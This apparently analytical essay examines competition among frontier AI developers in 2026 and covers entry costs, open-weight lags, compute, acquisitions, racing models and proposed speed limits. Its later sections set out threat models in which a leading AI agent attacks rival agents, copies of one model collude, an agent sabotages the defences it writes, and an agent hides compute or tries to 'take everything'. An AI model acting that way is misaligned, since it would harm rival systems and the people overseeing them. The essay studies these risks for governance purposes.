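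A newcomer also needs chips, training data and researchers, which are all in short supply. Many websites now block the programs that collect text for training. Researchers prefer to work where there are plenty of chips and other good researchers, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move.

These costs could leave the market with only a few developers, or one. Suppose customers pay $50 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer has to spend $10 billion a year to keep up. The market can then support five developers. If the cost of keeping up quadruples while the surplus from customers only triples, it can support three. Korinek and Vipra did not know which would grow faster. They thought network effects were less likely to produce one dominant company in AI than in social media, because a person who uses a chatbot gains little when other people join. But a developer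 with better models can use them to build the next ones faster, which might let a leader extend its lead.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which is mainly about how to measure progress. According to the Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan also revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that because this covers only "most" of the models, the largest may have used more.

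Renting enough chips to perform 10²⁶ operations would cost a newcomer roughly $140 million, which many companies could afford. This estimate is based on the H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might reach 40% of that in practice. At this rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which the estimate assumes rent for $2 each.

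But Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was almost $10 billion, about 70 times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Some of this paid for serving customers. Much of the rest presumably paid for research, since Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for experiments, generating training data and the later stages of training. Better algorithms have made training a model cheap for a company that already knows how, but learning how is expensive, and a company that fails cannot get the money back.

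### How far behind are the challengers?

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and its Grok-2 model was among the top three 17 months later. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the market was contestable for anyone willing to spend enough. But Baumol's theory also requires that a newcomer can leave without loss, which xAI could not have done. Few other newcomers have matched xAI's rise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models of late 2026, and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot, make some of the best open-weight ones. All five were in business by November 2024. The lead has passed between established developers more than it has passed to new ones.

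The established developers' models are close in capability. Anthropic's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. However, 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the form available to the public.

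Open-weight models are further behind. The table gives estimates from 2026 of how long ago the best closed models were as good as the best open-weight ones are now.

| Ability | When measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | January to May | 4 months on average |
| Hacking and computer security (UK government institute) | August | 4–7 months |
| Working out furniture assembly from photos | September | About 7 months |
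| Hacking and computer security (Epoch AI) | October | 6–7 months |

The first figure, from Epoch AI, corresponds to eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The August figure comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and the last two come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

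Rivals that stay a few months behind the frontier can still become a greater threat, because models that far behind are now good enough for more jobs. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 model for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over it in January 2025. They found that by August 2026, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

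Some of this catching up may depend on access to the leaders' models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which saves it a lot of research. The White House's science office said in July 2026 that Moonshot may have run a covert platform to distill American models on a large scale, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). If distillation matters as much as the committee fears, a leader could slow its challengers by releasing its best models later, or not at all.

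### Do customers switch?

According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. At the slowest rate, work that costs $1 today would cost about 11 cents in a year. Martindale (2026), in *The price of AI is crashing*, infers that loyalty to one supplier and long subscriptions have limited appeal when prices fall this fast. Falling prices also make it harder for an incumbent to lock in customers before a rival arrives, because customers have good reason not to sign a long contract if they expect much lower prices soon.

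Some American companies have turned to Chinese AI models. Two US House committees are investigating the security risks, and their chairs have written to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In their July 2026 letter to DoorDash, the chairs accept that start-ups and large companies may choose these models because they are capable, cheaper and easier to customise (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). Anysphere reportedly built its Composer 2 model on an open-weight model from Moonshot (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026).

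Like the electricity company that built its own track to a rival railway, Anysphere can now bargain with the leading developers even if it keeps buying from them. Smaller customers can gain this bargaining power more easily than small railway customers could, because anyone can download an open-weight model.

If the investigation led to limits on Chinese models, the leading American developers would lose some of their cheapest competitors, whether or not the security concerns were justified. Companies may also find it harder to switch than falling prices suggest. A person can change chatbots in a minute, but a company that has trained a model on its own data and built software around it would have to redo much of that work.

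### Do unreleased models hide a longer lead?

These lags compare models that the public can use. Kaplan's figures also include three models that Anthropic has not released, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that they scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on Anthropic's index, which puts the November model 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2. If eight points are worth about four months, as in Epoch AI's comparison, the November model is roughly three and a half months ahead of Anthropic's best public model. The best open-weight models would then be about seven or eight months behind the November model, compared with about four months behind the best public models.

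This estimate mixes two versions of the index and assumes that the challengers have no better unreleased models, though they may well have some. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November that predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra does. So comparing released models probably understates how far the leaders are ahead of open-weight developers, but gives little evidence of whether one leader is ahead of another.

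The lead is hard to measure even with inside information. OpenAI's figures show how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Kaplan warns that this measure doesn't capture what a model learns in later training. OpenAI's o3 predicted text less well than GPT-4.5 but scored higher on Anthropic's index, 149 to 137. A rival could therefore look far behind on one measure and nearly level on the other.

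A current lead matters more if it makes the next model arrive sooner. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which would put challengers at a disadvantage if they cannot buy whatever caused the speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks AI is the main cause and that its effect on researchers must be much larger than twofold. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If compute and labour count equally, researchers would have to do four to nine times as much work, and closer to ten times once the easy ideas have gone. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

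Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers work faster will also buy more chips for them, and that AI's share of the speed-up falls below half once this is taken into account. The argument uses a model in which

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

In this model, a challenger whose researchers get half as much done as the leader's needs about 2.3 times the leader's research compute to advance at the same rate. If Tadepalli is right, a rich newcomer can still catch up by buying chips. If Cotra is right and the effect compounds, matching a leader with a better internal model will keep getting more expensive, and newcomers will be less and less able to see this from public releases.

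Secrecy also makes entry harder. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is a sensible precaution against a dangerous race, but an incumbent worried about entry would also withhold that information.

Customers also cannot restrain unreleased models by switching to another developer's agent. Nobody outside Anthropic can replace an agent that works only inside Anthropic, so the restraint has to come from the company itself.

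### Are the leaders holding back?

Falling prices look like the restraint Baumol predicted. OpenAI cut the cost of generating text by 92% within 20 months of releasing GPT-4, according to Korinek and Vipra, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. OpenAI also tended to release an update soon after a competitor took first place on the leaderboard.

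But that habit is a response to competitors already in the market. And since models were becoming much cheaper to run, even a monopolist would have lowered its prices. Evidence that potential entrants also lower prices would have to show a developer's margins shrinking when a newcomer becomes likely, as the studies of Southwest did for airline fares. Nobody seems to have shown this for AI models.

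Anthropic's finances suggest that its prices are no longer as close to its costs. Its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year in August 2026, while its compute spending, including research, was running at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter. Salaries and other costs take up part of the difference, but a company under severe pressure from cheap models that trail it by a few months would probably not have this much left over.

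Anthropic provides the clearest case of a leader holding back, and its decision had little to do with entrants. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, 机器之心 reports. Rivals that carried on during the delay could close about a third of a four-month gap. An observer who saw only the delay might mistake it for fear of competition.

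### Are they building up?

Developers are accumulating compute. Anthropic's spending on it has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI. Some of this growth only keeps pace with the industry. In October 2026, Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. In November, Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips run agents more efficiently.

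A developer must therefore increase its compute 2.6 times a year just to keep its share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year, which would raise its share by about half each year. Starting from 10% of the world's AI compute, for example, it would reach about 24% in two years. Most of the world's AI compute is still used outside the frontier labs, including by smaller developers and companies that run open-weight models.

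Unmet demand is a more likely reason for this growth than deterrence. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and its *Topic Overview* (2026) found in November that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. An incumbent that builds to deter entry adds capacity it would not want if it were safe from entrants, whereas a developer that has to turn customers away would want more chips even if it had no rivals.

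Colossus 1, the data centre that held the record for computing power in late 2024, is also evidence against hoarding. Epoch AI lists its owner as SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, and its user as Anthropic. If SpaceXAI had wanted to keep compute from its competitors, it would hardly have let one of the strongest use the site.

A leader's motive for buying chips may not matter much to newcomers, because when chips are scarce, every chip the leader buys to serve its customers is one that a challenger cannot have. Outsiders could judge the motive better if they knew how developers divided their compute between customers and research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing such figures.

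### Are they buying up rivals?

In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these "acquisitions-by-proxy", because the buyer gets most of what it would get from a takeover and may avoid a merger review.

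The start-ups also seem to have realised that they could not afford the rising cost of frontier models, which suggests another explanation for the deals. If so, the buyers were acquiring companies that were about to drop out, and the deals prevented little competition. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma's test for drug companies would help here, since a buyer that wants to end a project stops developing it. Microsoft has since worked on its own models that compete with OpenAI's, so at least this buyer did not simply shut down a source of competition.

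A term in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round is better evidence of preemption. OpenAI asked its investors, including the chip maker Nvidia, not to invest in its rivals. The term mainly makes it harder for challengers to raise money, without improving OpenAI's models. Penalties for leaving a contract similarly make it harder for challengers to win customers.

Exclusive supply has become less common. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider, but in January 2025 it settled for a right of first refusal on new capacity, which let OpenAI go elsewhere if Microsoft declined. Anthropic uses data centres belonging to Amazon and SpaceXAI, and Google supplies it too. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for developers to switch providers and for others to get computing power and skilled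 workers, though they did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. In September 2025, the judge in the government's search case against Google barred the company from exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app. That ruling concerned a search monopolist that might have extended its position into AI, so it is more informative about how an incumbent from a neighbouring market could shut out rivals than about the AI developers themselves.

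### Which parts of the industry are most open?

Applications are the easiest part of the AI industry to enter. A start-up can rent a closed model or download an open one, and its biggest sunk cost may be its programmers' time. Anysphere, an application company, moved into models without training one from scratch. The danger to application companies comes from their model suppliers. Google and Microsoft build AI into their own office software, and a developer can give favoured customers its newest model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley.

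Developers of models a few months behind the frontier are the next most exposed to new entrants, because any newcomer can start from open weights for free, and several developers compete to provide them. Entering at the frontier is harder because it requires research that costs billions, and the leaders can better anticipate future developments than a newcomer can.

It is harder for a newcomer to build its own data centres. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of one site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about $35 billion. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months. At that rate, a newcomer that wants to hold the record in two years has to plan for nearly 11 times today's level. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in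 the third quarter. But a developer can rent space in someone else's data centre, so this barrier protects the owners of data centres more than it protects the leading developers.

The market for advanced chips is the least open to new entrants. Nvidia had 98% of the market for graphics chips in data centres in early 2024, by one estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite. By January 2026, its chips provided a little over 60% of the computing power of all AI chips, and Google's and Amazon's provided most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). The two figures measure different things, but Nvidia now has serious competition. Josh You found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the computing power of the chips Broadcom ships for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

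Unlike a start-up, Google and Amazon had their own data centres to fill, so they could enter the AI chip market without needing outside customers to cover their costs. Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running models, had perhaps the best-known alternative to Nvidia's chips. In December 2025 it licensed its technology to Nvidia, which also hired its founder.

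## Which market structures and rules make rivals a lasting restraint?

Nvidia's deal with Groq shows how a leader can absorb a challenger. A challenger can also be too slow to restrain the leader, or gain more by leaving it alone. Rivals are therefore a lasting restraint only if they can respond in time, the leader would lose a lot by attacking or absorbing them, and they have little reason to collude.

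### Four structures compared

| Structure | Can rivals respond in time? | Is attacking or absorbing them costly? | Do they lack a reason to collude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monopoly with only potential entrants | Only with a finished system | Usually not | Mostly |
| Two close rivals | Yes | Yes, while they stay close | No |
| Several rivals built on the same model | Yes, unless one flaw disables them all | No | Often not |
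| Several independent rivals | Yes, if they are not far behind | Yes | More than in the other cases |

Potential entrants alone are the least reliable check on the leader. An entrant with a finished model could launch it within days, but one that still has to train a model needs months, and the leader may be able to buy the company cheaply in that time. A potential entrant has little reason to collude, because it earns nothing while it stays out, unless it has a protected business elsewhere or the leader pays it to stay away.

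Two close rivals can respond to each other quickly, but they can also collude most easily. Suppose *n* rivals share a profit of 100 equally in every round. Any one of them could take the whole 100 once, after which nobody would earn anything. If *δ* is again the value today of a profit of 1 in the next round, keeping to the arrangement pays when

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two rivals need a *δ* of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, while five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. More rivals should therefore make collusion harder, but the formula assumes that each would take everything if it benefited from doing so. Copies of one model might share a goal and not be tempted to do this, and in one of the pricing experiments three copies charged higher prices than two did.

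Shared weaknesses also limit what a larger number can do against an attack. Suppose there is a chance *q* that the leader finds a flaw common to all its rivals, and that otherwise it has a chance *r* of beating each one separately. Its chance of beating all *n* of them is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*^*n*.

If *q* is 50% and *r* is 80%, the leader has a 90% chance against a single rival, 66% against five, 55% against ten, and never less than 50% however many it faces. In the earlier attack example, where the leader needed a 60% chance, five fully independent rivals were enough to deter it. Here it takes eight rivals, and if *q* were 60% or more, no number of rivals would deter it.

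An authority that only counted companies would miss such shared flaws. Developers that do not adapt the same open-weight model may still share flaws if they train on answers from the same stronger model or rely on the same security software. Several rivals with different methods and suppliers pass the three tests best, but they are expensive to maintain because each has to pay for its own research.

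### Keeping rivals able to respond

A rule could require the owners of large data centres to serve competing developers on equal terms. A challenger could then start training without first building a data centre, which would shorten the time it needs to catch up. SpaceXAI already lets Anthropic use one of its sites, so the rule would matter mainly where an owner wants to keep a competitor out. While chips are scarce, though, the rule would only change which developers get them.

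A second objection comes from *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), which considers how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Monitoring is feasible today partly because most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Scattering the chips would make monitoring harder and would be difficult to undo. Renting out time in monitored data centres would help challengers without scattering the chips.

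Interoperability can make a customer's threat to switch developers believable by lowering the cost of switching. Suppose a company would save $20,000 a month by moving to another developer's agent, but the move costs $300,000. The company would need 15 months to recover that cost, and by then both agents would probably be out of date. If common formats for data and instructions cut the cost to $40,000, the company would recover it in two months.

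The same rule could limit how entrenched an agent becomes, because its owner can replace it quickly only if a successor can take over its records and permissions. However, common formats could also help agents from different developers follow each other's behaviour, which makes collusion easier. Easy switching does not help with an agent that no one has the power to replace.

Open weights give challengers a starting point that a leader cannot buy up or delete once thousands of people have downloaded it. But Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Open weights therefore seem most useful as a restraint when the models are somewhat behind the frontier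 and not dangerous. As open models improve, it will be harder to ensure that they are not dangerous.

### Keeping rivals independent

*Merger control.* In the attack example, five independent rivals deterred the leader and four did not, so a leader that bought one of the five would have a reason to attack the rest. An authority that looked only at market shares might see little harm in that purchase. Drug companies' killer acquisitions clustered just below the size at which companies must notify the authorities, which suggests that buyers try to avoid such rules. Deals like Microsoft's with Inflection are not formally takeovers, so a rule would also have to cover licences and mass hiring. The main objection is that investors may fund fewer challengers if a leader cannot later buy them.

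*Limits on exclusive contracts.* In the earlier example, a penalty of 50 for leaving the incumbent's contract halved the chance of entry. A law that capped the penalty at 25 would restore the original chance of entry, and the contract would no longer earn the incumbent anything extra. A court has barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, though it is too early to know how much this helps other developers. Long contracts can help a newcomer finance its entry, so a limit that applied only to dominant firms would do less harm than a general ban.

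### Making an attack costly

*Stronger defences.* In the earlier example, a rival that trailed by 25 days could not finish its ten-day defence before the leader attacked. If the leading developer used its best model to build defences and gave them to everyone, the rival's defence would be ready on day ten despite its lag. But the leading agent might be the one planning an attack, in which case it could leave a gap in the defences it writes. Giving every rival the same defensive software would also create the kind of shared flaw that makes a large number of rivals ineffective.

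*Penalties for failed attempts.* If people or other agents could freeze a failed attacker's money, cut off its compute and delete its copies, failure would be worse than peace. In the earlier example, lowering the value of failure from 0 to −100 raised the chance of success the leader needed from 60% to 80%. Lowering it to −300 raises that chance only to 90%, and deterring a leader with a 99% chance of success would require lowering it to −3,900. Penalties therefore work best when independent rivals already make success doubtful.

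Someone also has to survive the attempt and be able to impose the penalty. A penalty that is equally severe for small and large offences could backfire, because an agent that expects to be deleted for hiding a little compute has nothing more to lose by trying to take everything.

The law can at least hold AI companies accountable. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that obeying AI legislation should not protect a developer from liability for the harm it causes. Such liability would give developers a reason to supervise their agents more closely, though it would not directly deter an agent that did not care what happened to its developer.

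### Balancing power between states

Governments face a similar problem when one state leads in AI and the others fear what it will do. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting a small security processor on each advanced AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip has done, or refuse computations that an agreement forbids. Aarne and Petrie describe several ways in which states could preserve a balance of power with or without these chips:

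- They could cap the size of models or the computing power used to train them. Better algorithms would still raise capabilities under the cap.
- They could cap the total compute in data centres. This would require tracking chips but no special hardware.
- They could give each other access to leading models, perhaps for payment, without letting anyone copy the weights.
- Each bloc could hold the power to disable much of the others' AI compute. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use this veto often, but it would give states that had fallen behind something to bargain with.

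These arrangements do well on the first test because a state could not simply switch the rules off. It would have to start making chips without the processor, which would give the others time to react.

They also depend on trust in the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and closely inspecting one in every thousand devices, which would give a 63% chance of catching someone who slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production. They also suggest that rival blocs each make a processor for the same chip, so that neither has to trust the other's design. Without such precautions, a processor in every advanced chip would be a weakness that all the rivals share.

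A balance of power would require leading states to give up a large advantage, so they might prefer to promise only that they will not threaten other states' survival. Aarne and Petrie point out that the other states could fall far behind while the leaders kept this promise, leaving them weak if a new threat appeared. Trailing states therefore have good reason to press for a balance of power early.

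*Demonstrating Restraint* examines whether a leading state, in this case the United States, could make such a promise believable, and finds that spending money to show good intentions would not work. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 50 to a state that means to keep its word and 90 to one that plans to dominate the others later. The aggressive state has more to gain, so it would spend any amount that the honest one would. In Roberts and Milgrom's example of limit pricing, by contrast, a low price was convincing because an inefficient firm would have lost money by copying it.

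A deposit that the state forfeits if it breaks its word is more promising, because it changes the state's later incentives. With these numbers, the deposit would have to be worth more than 40. In practice, the state might value world domination far more than any deposit, and its leaders might change after it makes the promise.

The state could instead make domination impossible, for example by building only AI systems that refuse to help with it. Other governments would then have to verify that every known system refuses and that no hidden system exists. The systems would also have to pass this refusal on to any successors they helped build. *Demonstrating Restraint* is more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals are unsure whether domination is possible or whether the United States wants it. Even partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war.

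### Competition can make developers less careful

Most of these measures are meant to keep rivals close to the leader, but a close rival also gives the leader a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams of human developers racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

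A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it also wins 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

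*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if this number is above 1. More teams lead to less safety, because each expects to win less often and so bears less of the danger it creates.

The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, so the largest possible difference in capability counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with three teams | Risk with five teams |
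|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Information raises the risk here because a team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has more reason to cut corners. At lower enmity, though, the risk can be lower when teams know one another's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, for example, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

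Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, whereas merger control is meant to limit mergers. They also recommend reducing enmity (*e*). For two teams that know everything, halving *e* lowers the risk from 42% to 23%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a promise by developers to share extreme profits, which might reduce enmity by making losing less painful.

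The case for secrecy is weaker than it looks in the table. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also want rivals to know less about each other, but Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement. Rendall and colleagues add that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

### Newer models of the race

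The original model has a single contest in which the winner takes everything. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead divides the race into many steps, at each of which a developer can work safely or save time and money by ignoring precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) builds on this and lets teams share the market in proportion to their speed, so a team that comes second still gets part of it.

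In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, developers choose how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe would destroy them all, but whoever arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer accepts it. The answer is

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*,

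where *N* is the number of developers, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* how much a head start matters and *π* the prize's share of what is at stake. With three developers and Gan's values, this is about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all three, a month's delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of only 0.25%, since no developer would gain on the others by hurrying.

| Arrangement | Length of the most dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
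|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the 75% assumption from a published scenario, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the levels. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%. The calibration fails if the most dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months.

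If only one of the three developers adopts the slow pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule achieves. If all three instead raise the share of compute they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, they respond by doing research faster, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord calls for controls and audits but does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

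In Gan's model, openness has an unexpected benefit. If every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real releases would have a weaker effect because they come late, leave some research private, and also reach foreign rivals.

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then became much more interested in the same practices. This is one chief executive's account of his own company, and Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's effort to lead also encourages others to race. Still, the account is a reason to doubt that developers always lose their position by prioritizing safety.

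In the attack model, several independent rivals can deter an AI agent from attacking, but in the racing models, having several developers may make it more likely that a dangerous agent is built in the first place. A common limit on development speed could in principle slow the race without reducing the number of rivals, provided that it does not make the leader's position permanent.

### Would a speed limit protect the leader?

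Amodei proposed such a limit in November 2026. The legislation he outlined would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would let the government block training or releases. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve later models. Amodei rejects a general pause. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

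Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 14 days would barely slow a dangerous race. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that even the proposed 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

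Other critics distrust the motive behind the plan. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called it regulatory capture, meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) also wants regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

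Whether a waiting period would protect the leader depends on who has to wait. Suppose each developer needs four months to build a new model with the help of its last one, and a follower is one model, or four months, behind. Suppose also that the waiting period lasts two and a half months and stops all progress.

- If both have to wait, each new model takes six and a half months. The follower is still one model behind, but this is now a lag of six and a half months.
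- If only a model that advances the frontier has to wait, the follower is one and a half months behind on the next model and overtakes the leader on the one after.

The first rule preserves the leader's position and even lengthens its lead in time, while the second brings rivals closer together. Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" leaves unclear which rule he means. In practice the effects would be smaller, because a developer can continue its research with older models. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so the delay will probably help rivals catch up much less than six weeks of complete inactivity would.

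Agreement between competitors also raises suspicions of collusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, and that pacing need not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), in The Patriot Post, accuses the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they can form a cartel. Gan replies in effect that a limit on research differs from an agreement on prices or output, and could even free computing power for customers. But companies that meet regularly to discuss how fast to develop have more opportunity to discuss prices too, so it would be safer for a public authority to set the pace.

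Compliance costs could also keep newcomers out. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that Sacks objected in October 2026 to a draft bill written by Anthropic. He said the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and so would eventually cover many start-ups. He allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

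Sacks has a point about the threshold. At the rental prices used earlier, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If assessments and audits cost $5 million a model, they would add more than a third to that start-up's training bill but almost nothing to Anthropic's quarterly compute bill of nearly $10 billion. A threshold set relative to the current frontier would exempt most newcomers, but it would also exempt dangerous models that were not among the most capable.
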